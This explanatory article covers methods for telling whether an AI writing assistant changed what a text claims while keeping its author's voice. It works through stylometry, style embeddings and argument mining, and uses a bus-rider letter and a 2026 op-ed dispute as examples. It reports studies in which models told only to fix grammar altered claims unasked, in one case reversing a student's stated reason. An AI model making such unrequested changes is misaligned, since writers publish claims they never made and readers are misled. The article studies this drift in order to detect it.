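# Detecting Changed Content Beneath an Unchanged Style in AI-Assisted Writing

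## The difference between a writer's voice and what a text claims

People use AI writing assistants, programs built on large language models (LLMs), to correct, shorten, expand and draft text that they publish or send under their own names. An assistant can change what a text claims without changing how it sounds, and vice versa. A changed claim is easy to miss when the text still sounds like its writer. Detecting such changes reliably requires methods from authorship studies, computational linguistics and experimental psychology.

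An argument over a newspaper column in August 2026 was about this difference. On 24 August *The Wall Street Journal* published "Let the Bond Market Speak", an op-ed by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller attacking Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's efforts to hold down yields on US government bonds. Some readers thought lines such as "This wasn't liquidity management, it was price management" sounded like a chatbot. The economist Claudia Sahm ran the column through Pangram, an AI detector, and posted the result: "100 percent of this text is AI." In an interview for NOTUS's *Billionaire Stanley Druckenmiller’s WSJ Op-Ed Criticizing Bessent Was Written With AI*, Druckenmiller said "of course I used AI", but denied that it had written the whole thing and said he had rejected many of its suggestions. "My name is on the piece," he added. "It's my message."

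The Journal backed Druckenmiller. Its editorial page editor, Paul Gigot, said the question was whether a column "reflects an author's original argument", and that nobody could doubt this one was Druckenmiller's genuine opinion. The newspaper found no breach of its policies and added no disclosure, as Nover reported in *Wall Street Journal defends billionaire's use of AI to write op-ed* (2026). Gigot then wrote a column comparing AI with the speechwriters whom politicians and chief executives employ. The column, which Roush quoted at length in *Much ado about artificial intelligence* (2026), said of Druckenmiller's earlier, human-assisted pieces and the disputed one that "in each case the ideas were his". Gigot's own staff, however, may not let AI draft anything. Many financial readers seem to have shared Gigot's priorities, if not his reasoning, since they paid more attention to the attack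 on Bessent than to the prose, according to Peck in *Stanley Druckenmiller makes AI writing a billionaire flex* (2026).

Pangram's result and Gigot's defence can both be right, because the first concerns who wrote the words and the second concerns who came up with the ideas. In *IDEALENS*, Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026) call these prose provenance and idea provenance. They point out that Gigot offered no evidence from the writing process, such as chat logs. Their detector, IdeaLens, gave the op-ed a 98.3% probability of AI ideas, above the cut-off of 86.3%, but they caution that this is a model's prediction, not direct evidence of how Druckenmiller worked. The score conflicts with Gigot's defence, and neither is based on a draft of the op-ed.

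Gigot's defence also conflates whether the ideas came from Druckenmiller with whether he endorsed them. Gigot wrote that what matters is the argument an author "makes and stands behind", but a person can stand behind an argument that a speechwriter or a chatbot supplied. Druckenmiller's statement "It's my message" is good evidence that he endorsed the published text, but much weaker evidence about where its arguments came from.

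Two other columns from the same month leave similar gaps. The *Financial Times* appended a note to a piece by the Harvard professor Ricardo Hausmann, explaining that AI had condensed a longer draft and that the newspaper's code forbids AI in the writing process. Readers could not tell from the note whether the condensing had removed a claim or a qualification. Albergotti reported in *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages* (2026) that Pangram scored a *Washington Post* essay by the Dartmouth provost Santiago Schnell as 100% AI-written. Schnell replied, according to the same report, that the essay came from his own thinking and that he had used ChatGPT to check grammar and "refine a few arguments". Refining an argument may mean smoothing a sentence or replacing a premise, and readers would need the earlier draft to see which happened here.

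### Style, content and commitment

An example, invented for the purpose, helps to fix the terms. A bus rider drafts a few lines for a local paper. This is the source draft, the text before the assistant works on it:

> I've ridden the 14 bus for nine years. Most mornings it's late. I think the city should try a bus lane on Mill Street for a year, though shop owners may lose some parking.

The assistant returns the assisted version:

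> I've ridden the 14 bus for nine years. Most mornings it's late. I think the city should put a bus lane on Mill Street for good, though shop owners will hardly notice.

Style, or voice, is how a text is written: its word habits, syntax, punctuation, rhythm and tone. The rider's style is almost unchanged. The contractions, short flat sentences and "I think" are still there. Of the draft's 34 words, 27 remain in their original order, and the replacements ("for good", "hardly notice") are phrases this writer might well use.

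A text's content is its claims, reasons, evidence, qualifications and conclusion. Here the content has changed a good deal. A one-year trial has become a permanent lane, and the text now barely mentions the cost to shop owners.

A claim is one statement that a reader can accept or reject on its own, such as "Most mornings it's late." The last sentence of the source draft contains two claims, a proposal about the lane and an admission about parking, because a reader could accept the admission but reject the proposal. Stance is the position a text takes for or against a proposition. Both versions favour a bus lane on Mill Street, so a check that compared only their stances would pass the edit.

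Part of what such a check would miss is a change in commitment, meaning how strongly and how widely a text asserts a claim. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, illustrates this with small words. Changing "the effect may persist" to "the effect will persist" rules out the possibility that the effect disappears, and changing "often" to "always" rules out exceptions. "Some" and "all" differ in the same way, as do "roughly 1.5 percent" and "exactly 1.5 percent". Kaliutau's test is to look for a situation that the source permits and the rewrite rules out, which doesn't require knowing which situation is real. For example, if a Mill Street grocer loses three parking spaces and is furious, that is consistent with "may lose some parking" but makes "will hardly notice" false.

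Shifts of this size can pass from one text to the next. Kaliutau cites a study by Sumner and colleagues of news coverage of health research that had found only correlations. When the university's press release overstated the findings as cause and effect, 81% of the news stories did too, compared with 18% when the release avoided the overstatement. This is an association, and the study predates AI assistants, but it gives some idea of how a careless edit can affect what later readers are told.

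Some words contribute to both style and content. A writer who often says "perhaps" has a verbal habit, but each "perhaps" also limits a claim. Style measurements count common words like "because", which also marks one statement as the reason for another. *Voice Under Revision* (2026), a study of how LLMs rewrite personal narratives, found that the models cut causal connectives and increased abstraction, which moved the texts from explicit reasoning towards compressed interpretation. Such a change affects both style and content. In practice, an edit counts as a change of content under Kaliutau's test if it alters what the text rules out or removes a reason, even if it also changes the style.

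Psychologists of writing made a similar distinction long before LLMs. The model that John R. Hayes and Linda Flower published in 1980 separated planning, in which a writer works out what to say, from translating, which turns the plan into sentences. Rajendhran and colleagues build on that tradition when they define a document's ideas as what its author decided to say, including its claims, events and organisation. Some writers plan everything first and others plan as they go, so planning and wording are not separate stages. Hayes's *Modeling and Remodeling Writing* (2012) even removed planning and reviewing from the model as separate processes. Drawing up a written plan takes goals, ideas, sentences and typing, so it is itself a complete act of writing. Revising is also writing, but it starts from a problem in an existing text.

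Hayes notes that writers produce more language than they write down, and that they edit some sentences because the sentences don't convey what they mean. When an assistant supplies finished sentences, the writer still has to check that they convey the intended meaning. A writer who skips this check may publish a decision that the assistant made, even after using it "only for the wording."

### Why drift depends on the request

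Content drift is a change in content between the source draft and the assisted version that the writer neither asked for nor knowingly accepted. Comparing the two texts can show that the content changed, but identifying drift also requires knowing whether the writer asked for or knowingly accepted the change.

In the bus letter, whether a change counts as drift depends on what the rider asked for or agreed to. If the rider typed "fix my spelling", both changes to the last sentence are drift. If the rider typed "make it bolder, I want the lane to be permanent", then "for good" carries out an instruction, and only the line about shop owners is drift. If the rider has the route number wrong, the assistant flags it, and the rider agrees to the correction, the edit changes a factual claim but helps the rider. A measure that counted every altered claim as damage would lower an assistant's score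 for catching errors.

Requests for edits are often vague about how much the content may change. "Shorten it" permits omissions, but it hardly permits removing the one qualification that kept a claim true. "Improve it" could be read generously to permit almost any change. Before looking at the outputs, an evaluator has to decide how much change each instruction allows, and should write that decision down.

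A model told to make a narrow edit may still change what a text claims. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, gave models student essays from 2021 on self-driving cars. One student had written that, since the perks did not outweigh the cons, "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". Told to edit only the grammar, Anthropic's Claude Haiku dropped "perhaps" and added a condition about implementing the cars efficiently. It also reversed the student's reason to "since the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which supports the opposite of the conclusion that follows. In its main set-up, the study also gave the models an expert's comments on each draft, so an evaluator would need to see those comments before calling every added phrase unrequested, though it seems very unlikely that a comment asked for the reversal.

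A writer who pastes the returned letter into an email without rereading it has not knowingly accepted the changes. Satisfaction with the text is also weak evidence that the writer noticed a "may" turning into a "will", because people can be satisfied with writing that they find unlike them. In a second part of the same study, Abdulhai and colleagues had 100 people write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, 55 of them with access to an LLM. Those who relied on it heavily rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than people without access did, yet reported about the same satisfaction. Showing the writer each changed claim and asking whether it is what they meant is a better test of whether they accept the changes.

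### Three questions, and the evidence each one needs

People arguing about AI-assisted writing easily confuse three questions: whether the content changed between drafts, whose ideas are in the final text, and whether the assistant changed the writer's mind. Answering one doesn't settle the others. If someone asks a chatbot for an argument and then has it faithfully polished, the content hasn't drifted, but hardly any of the ideas are their own. The bus rider's letter has drifted, though most of its ideas are still the rider's, and the rider may want a one-year trial as much as ever.

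An evaluator needs both drafts to tell whether the content changed. To classify the change as drift, the evaluator also needs the instruction and some record of what the writer accepted. Three tools come up repeatedly in this work.

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, with similar texts getting similar numbers. The distance between the embeddings of two drafts is a single measure of how much the text has changed. It does not show which claim changed, and a change of style can also affect it.

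One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "The effect will persist" entails "the effect may persist", but not the other way round, so checking both directions shows whether an edit has strengthened or weakened a claim. In the bus letter, neither version of the parking clause entails the other, so the assistant replaced the original claim with a different one.

An LLM judge is a language model used to assess a text or compare a pair of texts. Abdulhai and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o as a judge to label each essay as for, against or neutral. LLM judges are cheap and flexible, but Kaliutau found that these judges approved a changed commitment more often when another model had reworded the prose around it.

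It is harder to tell whose ideas a text contains, and the evidence is often worse. *Value Over Language Model* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) describes a peer reviewer who reads a paper closely and finds, among other flaws, that a proof breaks down when n = 2. She gives her list to an LLM, which writes it up as a full review. A detector of AI prose would probably flag the review, even though she did the part that matters, which was finding the flaws. Her prompt would quickly show that. Prompts and logs are the best evidence of whose ideas a text contains, but they can still mislead, because a point that someone types into one chatbot may have come from another.

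When only the final text survives, readers can only estimate its origin. IdeaLens is one attempt to do this, and Sharma and colleagues make another using surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a language model gives to a piece of text. A word to which the model gives a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word at one in a thousand has about 10 bits. If a text's content is no more surprising than what the model writes from a bare description of the task, the author has added little that the model did not already have. The method therefore needs the finished document and a description of the task, but not the prompt. A related measure by Xie and colleagues compares how surprising the output is with and without the writer's input, so its main form requires a record of that input.

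Drafts and logs can't show whether the assistant changed the writer's mind. Finding out takes an experiment that randomly assigns writers to different assistants or to none, and measures their opinions separately from their essays. In the happiness study, the share of essays that took a neutral position was 68.9% higher among heavy LLM users than in the group without access. Abdulhai and colleagues concluded that the essays failed to convey what their writers thought. That may be right, but the assistant may also have made some writers more neutral, in which case the essays conveyed their opinions accurately. Or undecided people may have had the LLM do more of the writing, since access was assigned at random but participants chose how heavily to use it.

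## Checking whether the style is still the writer's

Researchers developed stylometry mainly to determine who wrote a text. The stylometric task closest to checking an assistant's work is authorship verification, which means determining whether the same person wrote two texts. An evaluator checking an assistant's work already knows whose name is on the text and wants to find out whether its style still falls within the range of that person's unassisted writing.

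### From writing samples to a threshold

The evaluator starts by collecting texts that the writer produced alone, which can be difficult. Stanley Druckenmiller had human helpers on his earlier columns, so a profile built from those columns would describe his style and theirs together.

The samples should also resemble the assisted version in genre, date and manner of writing, because style varies with all of these. *Authorship Identification Under Domain Shift* (Wang, 2023, revised 2026), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which 18 people typed new essays into a browser without AI. The essays had simpler vocabulary and shorter sentences than the same people's earlier formal writing, and differed from it on 12 of 15 common stylistic features. For six nineteenth-century French novelists, a classifier's mean probability that two works shared an author also fell with time, from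 0.949 for works published within a year of each other to 0.811 for works fifteen years apart.

If the source draft survives, it is the best control because it shares the assisted version's topic, date and occasion. If the assisted version differs more in style from the writer's other texts than the draft does, the edits are the likely cause.

The samples also need to be long. A study by Eder, which Wang reviews, found that reliably attributing a novel in English, German, Polish or Hungarian takes at least about 5,000 words, while Latin prose needs about half as many. At 1,000 words, more than 60% of the attributions were false. Verification can work with shorter samples. On a German benchmark, F1, a score that combines precision and recall, rose from about 0.78 at 25 words to nearly 1 at 900.

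Next the evaluator chooses which features to count. Four families are common:

- Function words are grammatical words such as "the", "but" and "of". In a controlled experiment with eight Dutch students, 60 of them were enough to tell which of two students wrote a text 81.5% of the time.
- Character sequences are short runs of letters, spaces and punctuation, such as "ing". They pick up word endings, spelling and fragments of common words all at once, which makes them effective and hard to interpret.
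- Punctuation adds a good deal for its size. In a study of forty newspaper columnists, including it raised accuracy from 45% to 61%.
- Syntax, meaning the grammatical structure that a parser assigns to each sentence, has a mixed record. In one study that researchers often cite for the topic-independence of syntax, it lost to a character-based model on three of four tasks.

Each of these families partly reflects content. A critic who reviews plays will use the letters "th" more than usual because of the word "theatre". Even function words can vary with the subject, as four of ten frequent ones did in articles by two Greek journalists. The same study suggests using only measures that do not vary with topic. With 22 such measures, a classifier could no longer tell articles on culture from articles on politics (49%, down from 79.5%), but it still recognised the journalist 93% of the time, down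 from 96%.

The third step is the comparison. The best-known measure is Delta, which the literary scholar John Burrows published in 2002. It uses the most frequent words in a collection of texts by many writers. For each word i, the evaluator computes its mean frequency μᵢ across the collection and its standard deviation σᵢ, which shows how much writers differ in using it. The word's frequency fᵢ in a text T then becomes a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which the text departs from the mean:

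zᵢ(T) = (fᵢ(T) − μᵢ) / σᵢ

Delta is the average absolute difference between the z-scores of two texts A and B over n words:

Delta(A, B) = (1/n) × Σ |zᵢ(A) − zᵢ(B)|

Suppose a columnist asks an assistant to edit a new piece, and the evaluator counts how often three words appear. The invented figures below are frequencies per thousand words.

| Word | Mean, many writers | Standard deviation | Columnist's own texts | Assisted version | z, own texts | z, assisted |
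|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 60 | 8 | 52 | 56 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| but | 5 | 1.5 | 8 | 6.5 | +2.0 | +1.0 |
| I | 20 | 10 | 35 | 30 | +1.5 | +1.0 |

The z-scores differ by 0.5, 1.0 and 0.5, so Delta is 2.0 / 3, or about 0.67. The drop in "but" counts for twice as much as the rise in "the", although it is smaller in raw terms, because writers vary less in how often they use "but". A real analysis would use far more words, and most measures of this kind work best with the 1,000 to 2,000 most frequent. Many analysts now scale each text's list of z-scores to the same overall magnitude before comparing, since the pattern of a writer's high and low scores identifies the writer better than the size of those scores does.

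A Delta of 0.67 means little until the evaluator knows how much the columnist's writing varies without help. If there are ten earlier columns, the evaluator can remove one, build a profile from the other nine, measure the removed column's distance from that profile, and repeat this for each column. If the ten distances run from 0.45 to 0.85, the assisted version looks ordinary for this columnist. If the evaluator uses the highest of the ten distances as the threshold, a new unassisted column has about a one in eleven chance of exceeding it, because each of the eleven columns is equally likely to be the farthest from the others. With more earlier columns, the evaluator can set a threshold that produces fewer false alarms.

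The evaluator also needs texts by other people, because a columnist whose style varies a lot will have a loose threshold, and many colleagues' texts might pass it too. In the example, a colleague with z-scores of +0.5, 0 and −0.5 would be at a distance of 1.83 from the columnist, well outside the threshold. The impostors method includes this check, since it tests whether two texts are more similar to each other than to a background set by other writers. Some systems can also return "undecided", which is sensible when a score falls near the threshold.

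The procedure would fail on the bus rider's letter from the previous section because the letter is too short. It has 34 words, so each word amounts to 29 per thousand. With the figures in the table, replacing one word with "the" would raise the z-score for "the" by 3.7.

### Embeddings trained on authorship

Counting words requires someone to choose the features. With a learned style embedding, a neural network instead learns from examples which properties of a text to use. Most of these networks learn from authorship, on the assumption that texts by the same person share a style and texts by different people usually don't. Forum usernames provide the author labels, so nobody has to add them by hand.

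Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022), in *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, trained networks on posts from 100 Reddit communities. In their main set-up each training example has three posts: an anchor, another post by the same author, and a post by somebody else. The network turns each post into a list of numbers, and training adjusts the network to reduce this loss, where d is the distance between two lists:

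loss = max(0, d(anchor, same author) − d(anchor, other author) + margin)

The loss is zero when the other author's post is further from the anchor than the same author's post by at least the margin. The team trained on 210,000 such examples.

Some of the features the networks learned are very small. When Wegmann and colleagues sorted posts into seven groups with their best model, one group consisted almost entirely of posts without a final punctuation mark. In another, 90% of posts used a curly apostrophe, compared with an average of about 0% elsewhere. These are real habits, but they can also come from a phone or a word processor. An evaluator should probably convert both texts to the same typography before comparing them, or an assistant that changes only the apostrophes may seem to have changed the voice.

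A more serious weakness is that people tend to write about the same things. If someone always posts about tomatoes, a network can match their posts by topic rather than style. Wegmann and colleagues tried to prevent this by taking the different-author post from the same conversation as the anchor, so that topic would no longer separate the two. They measured the results with AUC, the probability that a random pair of posts by one author scores as more similar than a random pair by two authors, where 0.5 is chance. A network trained without any control for content scored 0.79 when the different-author pairs came from anywhere on the site, but only 0.58 when they came from the same conversation. The conversation-controlled network scored 0.71 on the first test, which was lower, but still scored 0.69 on the second.

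### How much content leaks into a style score

Wegmann and colleagues also devised a more direct test, STEL-or-Content, which checks whether a measure places an anchor sentence closer to a sentence with the same style or to one with the same content. In an invented example, the anchor is "Most mornings it's late." One candidate, "Most mornings it is late", has the same content but no contraction. The other, "The soup's cold", shares only the contraction with the anchor. A pure measure of style should place the anchor closer to "The soup's cold".

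The original RoBERTa, the general language model on which the networks were built, chose by style in 5% of cases. Training on authorship raised this to 24% without content control and to 42% with same-conversation control. Guessing would give 50%, so even the best network chose by content more often than by style. Scores also varied widely between features. The conversation-controlled network scored 69% on formality but 4% on contractions. It could detect contractions, since it matched them 99% of the time in an ordinary version of the test where content could not help, but shared content nearly always outweighed them.

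The test is hard because the wrong candidate repeats most of the anchor's words. A model can also score well by penalising shared content without capturing much style, so Wegmann and colleagues advise reading the score alongside other tests.

A style embedding that also encodes content can mislead an evaluator in either direction. A source draft and its assisted version usually have much the same content, so the embedding will place them close together even if the writer's style is gone. If the evaluator instead compares the assisted version with the writer's essays on other subjects, the difference in content makes its style seem less like the writer's than it is.

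Experiments on longer samples are more encouraging. Wang, Aggazzotti and colleagues (2023), in *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?*, studied LUAR, an embedding that combines many short texts by one person into a single list of numbers. They retrained it on text with every noun, main verb, adjective and adverb blanked out. This removed nearly half the words, but the retrained versions were only slightly worse at finding other texts by the same author, and sometimes better. Blanking out nouns alone made very little difference.

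The team then did the reverse, using an automatic paraphraser to change the wording while keeping most of the meaning. They scored each search by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right author always comes first and 0.5 if always second. On Amazon reviews, LUAR's score fell from 0.266 to 0.025, while the score for SBERT, an embedding that mainly represents meaning, fell from 0.165 to 0.069. LUAR's much larger drop is good evidence that it depends heavily on wording.

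The masking result shows only that a network can recognise authors without content words. A network trained with those words may still use them. Wang and colleagues say that their models probably carry some topical signal, and they doubt that anyone can remove all the content from a text while keeping its style. LUAR also scores only 3% on a five-feature version of STEL-or-Content, where style and content compete within a single sentence. This low score is compatible with the masking result because the masking study gave LUAR sixteen posts or reviews at a time, which contain many repeated habits, whereas one sentence may contain only one contraction.

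That 3% comes from *StyleDistance* (2024), in which Patel, Zhu and colleagues tried to fix the training data. Reddit users rarely write the same thing in two styles, so the team had GPT-4 do it. For each of 40 style features, such as active voice or contractions, GPT-4 wrote 100 pairs of near-paraphrases, one sentence with the feature and one with less of it or none. Human judges agreed with the labels 92% of the time. In training, an active sentence about a handbag might have an active sentence about tropical diseases as its match and the passive version of the handbag sentence as its mismatch.

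Training on these examples alone gave a STEL-or-Content average of 31%, and mixing them with Reddit data gave 29%. The Reddit-trained model of Wegmann and colleagues averaged 22% on the same five features. The score for contractions rose from 2% to 22%. When Patel and colleagues cut the training set to 34 features that excluded the tested ones, the average dropped back to 22%. The method seems to work best for features included in the training set, and an individual's voice may depend on others.

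The clearest demonstration of leakage comes from Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Style or Content?*, who used English translations of the Bible. The same passages exist in every translation, so the team could control exactly how much the content gave away. They trained classifiers to tell which of two translations a passage came from, and varied the overlap in content between the translations with a parameter:

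α = 1 − I(C; S) / H(S)

Here H(S) is the uncertainty about which translation a passage comes from, and I(C; S) is how much of that uncertainty disappears once one knows which passage it is. At α = 0 each passage appears in only one translation, so recognising the passage is enough to identify the translation, but at α = 1 every passage appears in both, so only the wording can identify it.

A classifier trained at α = 0 scored 94.9% when content also predicted the translation in the test data. When content did not predict it, the score fell to 55.3%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. A classifier trained at α = 1 scored 87.4% and 86.7% on the same two tests. A little shared content in training was not enough to prevent the drop, since a classifier trained at α = 0.4 scored only 75.5% on the second test.

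The classifier with the best ordinary test score had therefore learned the least about style. High accuracy in a style checker means little unless the test separated style from topic. But the experiment used one type of model, and two Bible translations don't differ in quite the same way as two people's writing, so the exact figures may be different for other models or for individual writers.

In *Explainable Disentangled Representation Learning for Generalizable Authorship Attribution*, Man, Pham and colleagues (2026) tried to separate style from content within the network by giving each its own encoder. A third component has to reconstruct the document from the two outputs. It also has to judge whether two style outputs come from the same author and whether two content outputs share a topic, and explain each judgement in words. The system did better than LUAR at finding the right author,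 with mean reciprocal ranks of 97.0 against 93.4 on Amazon reviews and 61.0 against 60.1 on the PAN21 benchmark, on a scale of 0 to 100. The first training stage, which did not use separate encoders, scored 94.0 and 57.9, so the second stage added about three points on each.

A model can identify authors well and still rely on content. In an earlier study of Amazon reviews, a model that used only content words verified authors about as well as one without access to them, with F1 scores of 0.795 and 0.786. *STEB* (2026), a benchmark of 96 datasets in seven languages, measures author retrieval and content independence separately. LUAR had the best retrieval score, 77.64, but scored only 0.106 for content independence. The conversation-controlled model from Wegmann and colleagues scored 45.87 for retrieval and 0.323 for content independence. No model did well on both, according to Wang's account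 of the results. Strong general-purpose embeddings are no substitute for style models either. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, one of the top five models on a leading general benchmark, ranked poorly on *STEB*.

An evaluator can run a small version of these tests before trusting any measure, using a few texts by the writer on different topics and a few by other people on one of those topics. If the measure places the other people's texts closer to the writer's text on that topic than the writer's own texts on other topics are, it is measuring the topic.

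### Features that belong to both sides

All these methods assume that a feature is either style or content, but hedges such as "perhaps" are often both, as the previous section explained. The first person and anecdotes are often both, too.

Patel and colleagues include "Usage of Certain Tone" in their list of 40 style features. Their method treats two sentences that differ in certainty as having nearly the same content. But the sentences may well make different claims under Kaliutau's test of what each version rules out. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that some of their features, such as sarcasm, blur the line between style and content.

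The first person has a similar double role. "I saw the bus come late" reports what a witness saw, while "the bus comes late" states a general fact, and a reader would check them differently. Pronouns also convey facts about the writer. Wegmann and colleagues note that if one post mentions "my husband" and another in the same conversation mentions "my wife", the posts probably have different authors, whatever their style.

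An anecdote makes a text sound personal, and it may also be the only evidence in it. For example, a bus rider's letter might complain that the 14 bus is usually late. If an assistant cut "I've ridden the 14 bus for nine years", the letter would sound less like its writer, and readers would lose their reason to believe the complaint.

Such features are part of how people sound, so removing them from the style measure altogether would be a mistake. Burrows, however, removed personal pronouns from his word lists in early work to reduce the influence of subject matter. A reasonable compromise is to calculate the style score with and without these features. If the two scores differ, the assistant has mainly changed words that may carry claims, and reviewers should first compare the content of passages containing those words. The content check should include every hedge, first-person report or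 anecdote that the assistant altered, even if the scores match.

### How much of the voice survives

In one study that Wang reviews, heavy rewriting by a language model reduced LUAR's accuracy at recognising bloggers by 66.5 percentage points, while a conventional grammar corrector reduced it by 15. On a collection of news articles, heavy rewriting made no significant difference. The study attributed this to topic, because each journalist in the collection covers a fixed beat and could be recognised by subject matter. An evaluator who looked only at the news result might have decided that the model preserved every writer's voice.

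van Nuenen (2026), in *Voice Under Revision*, gave 300 personal stories to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The stories averaged 244 words and came from oral histories, Reddit and other collections. He asked each model to improve the story, to rewrite it, or to improve it while preserving "the author's voice and emotional tone", and measured 13 features of style before and after.

When simply asked to improve the stories, all three models moved all 13 features in the same direction. Contractions fell by 31% and first-person pronouns by 9%, vocabulary became more varied, and the share of stories with at least one dash rose from 26% to 72%. Abdulhai and colleagues also found shifts in the kinds of words used in edited essays. Asking for a rewrite had much the same effect as asking for improvement. Asking the models to preserve the voice made the average change 32% smaller, but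 most features still moved in the same direction. That request did more to stop the models from adding flourishes than from removing pronouns and function words.

van Nuenen then tested whether the style of a rewrite was enough to find its original among the 300 stories. Using Delta, he matched 15.7% of GPT-5.4's rewrites, 2.3% of Claude's and 0.3% of Gemini's, where guessing would give 0.3%. A second method based on character sequences gave similar results. The stories are too short for a verdict on any one of them, but across 300 the loss of individual style is hard to dispute.

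It is less clear that the content survived. van Nuenen compared embeddings of each story and its rewrite, found average similarities of 0.84 to 0.90, and concluded that the changes were mainly to form. But two texts can easily be that similar even when a claim has changed. In one of his own examples, the writer explains a message to a stranger online by saying "I genuinely love to keep everyone around me happy, including strangers". Claude, told to preserve the voice, wrote "Even strangers. Maybe especially strangers." It added the idea that the writer may care more about strangers than about anyone else, in a chatty fragment that could pass for the writer's voice.

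People can put some of their voice back by editing, though less than they think. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), Baumler, Bao and colleagues ran a pre-registered study, filing their hypotheses before they collected the data. The 81 participants in the analysis wrote pieces in which personal style matters, such as wedding vows and letters of apology. Each wrote two pieces alone. For four others, they listed some details, received a draft of about 150 words from OpenAI's o4-mini, and edited it to sound like them.

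Editing moved the drafts closer to the participants' own writing, by about half a standard deviation when measured with LUAR (g = 0.55), and more towards each person's own style than towards human writing in general. The edited texts were still much closer to LLM-generated text than to the participants' own (g = −1.43), and they resembled one another more than the unassisted texts did.

On average, however, the participants rated the edited texts as representing their style just as well as the pieces they had written alone (g = 0.01). Their ratings correlated only weakly with LUAR's scores (0.244).

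Some of the gap probably comes from traces of the model that participants missed, but the measurement also has problems, so the gap doesn't establish that people can't tell when a text isn't theirs. LUAR had only two reference texts per person, which could be as short as 150 characters each and came from different writing tasks than the edited text. Since LUAR picks up content as well as style, an edited apology might score as unlike its author partly because the reference texts were vows and a eulogy. Baumler and colleagues say they may have underestimated how well the edited texts captured people's styles. People may also care about different features from those LUAR measures. For instance, edits that added nonstandard spelling or punctuation brought texts closer to the participant's own writing, but few people would consider typos central to their voice.

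An evaluator should therefore collect both a style score and the writer's own judgement of the style, and report them separately. Neither was a check on content in this study. Participants said they corrected facts in about 31% of the edited texts, for example by changing "Zoom" to "WhatsApp video call". Those corrections could leave the style score almost unchanged.

Models can also try to imitate a particular person from samples. Wang reviews several recent tests, and the results depend on the model, the kind of text and the checker:

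- Zeng and Nini (2026) had GPT-4o impersonate people in emails, text messages and social media posts. It mostly failed to get past established verification systems, including LUAR. Some systems found the impersonations easier to reject than ordinary texts by other people, because the model's vocabulary was too varied.
- Ishihara (2026) tested ChatGPT imitations of 300 Amazon reviewers, using a measure on which 1 means that a comparison provides no useful evidence about authorship. The imitations scored between 0.967 and 1.002, compared with 0.677 for genuine reviews.
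- Icard and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier that recognised the authors of French literary texts 96.6% of the time. It assigned 66.4% of the imitations to the intended author. For Proust, this worked for 84.4% of Mistral's imitations but only 49.0% of GPT's.
- Alperin and colleagues (2025) got 78% of targeted impersonations of fan-fiction writers past a verifier built on BigBird, a language model for long texts.

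When an assistant is simply asked to write like someone, the text often contains detectable traces of the imitation, but a more determined attempt can get past some checkers. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may imitate style better. A style match is therefore weak evidence that the person wrote the text, particularly if the assistant had samples of their writing to copy.

### What a style match licenses

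If the assisted version falls within the writer's own range, and the measure has passed a test for leaked content, the evaluator can say the voice is intact on the chosen features. The match is not evidence that the claims are intact.

A one-word edit can change a column's meaning while barely changing its Delta. Suppose an assistant changes one "may" to "will" in a column of 1,000 words, and so presents a possible outcome as certain. The frequency of each word changes by one per thousand. If the standard deviation of each is also one per thousand, two z-scores move by 1. Delta, averaged over 300 words, changes by at most 2/300, or less than 0.007. The columnist's unassisted pieces in the earlier example varied between 0.45 and 0.85, so nobody would notice the difference.

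A learned embedding has no fixed formula of this kind, but training it to exclude content has a similar effect. The more content it excludes, the less a changed claim affects the score. An embedding that still captures some content may respond to a changed claim, but it also responds when the writer changes topic.

A failed style match doesn't show that the content has changed, either. An assistant may expand every contraction and add a dozen commas without changing any claim. To find out whether the claims have changed, the evaluator has to list them for each version.

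## Listing the claims and the structure of the argument

Two research fields have methods for listing the claims in a text. Argument mining extracts claims, premises (the reasons a writer gives for a claim) and the relations between them, which together form a graph. Claim decomposition, which comes from fact-checking, splits a text into short statements that make sense on their own. IdeaLens also starts by reducing a text to an outline, and the surprisal method of Sharma and colleagues starts by reducing it to fact records, but both are meant to judge whose ideas the text contains.

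### From sentences to an argument graph

Argument mining is usually defined as automatically identifying the structure of inference and reasoning in a text, a definition that *Limited Generalizability in Argument Mining* (Feger, Boland and Dietze, 2025) cites from a 2019 survey by Lawrence and Reed. One of the most widely used schemes comes from Christian Stab and Iryna Gurevych, who applied it to 402 student essays from an online forum in *Parsing Argumentation Structures in Persuasive Essays* (2016). The scheme has three kinds of component (a major claim that states the author's overall position, claims, and premises) and two kinds of relation (support and attack). Another early collection, the Argumentative Microtexts, treats each short text as an imagined exchange between its author and an opponent.

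The work usually has four steps, which the bus rider's letter can illustrate:

1. Segment the text into units. The letter's first two sentences are one unit each, and the third splits at "though" into a proposal and an admission.
2. Separate argumentative units from the rest. A greeting would go, but "I've ridden the 14 bus for nine years" stays, because it supports the complaint that follows.
3. Label each unit. The proposal is the major claim, and the other units are premises for or against it.
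4. Link the units, by deciding which pairs are related and whether the relation is support or attack.

This gives four claims for each version. Square brackets mark words that come from the context.

| | Source draft | Assisted version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | I've ridden the 14 bus for nine years. | I've ridden the 14 bus for nine years. |
| 2 | Most mornings [the 14 bus is] late. | Most mornings [the 14 bus is] late. |
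| 3 | I think the city should try a bus lane on Mill Street for a year. | I think the city should put a bus lane on Mill Street for good. |
| 4 | Shop owners may lose some parking [because of the lane]. | Shop owners will hardly notice [the lane]. |

The graph has three links:

| Link | Source draft | Assisted version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | support | support |
| 2 to 3 | support | support |
| 4 to 3 | attack | weak support, if any |

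In the draft, the loss of parking counts against the lane. In the assisted version, claim 4 plays down that objection, so the letter no longer contains any reason to oppose the lane. But the word "though" appears in both versions, so a miner that relies on it might label the link an attack in both and miss the change.

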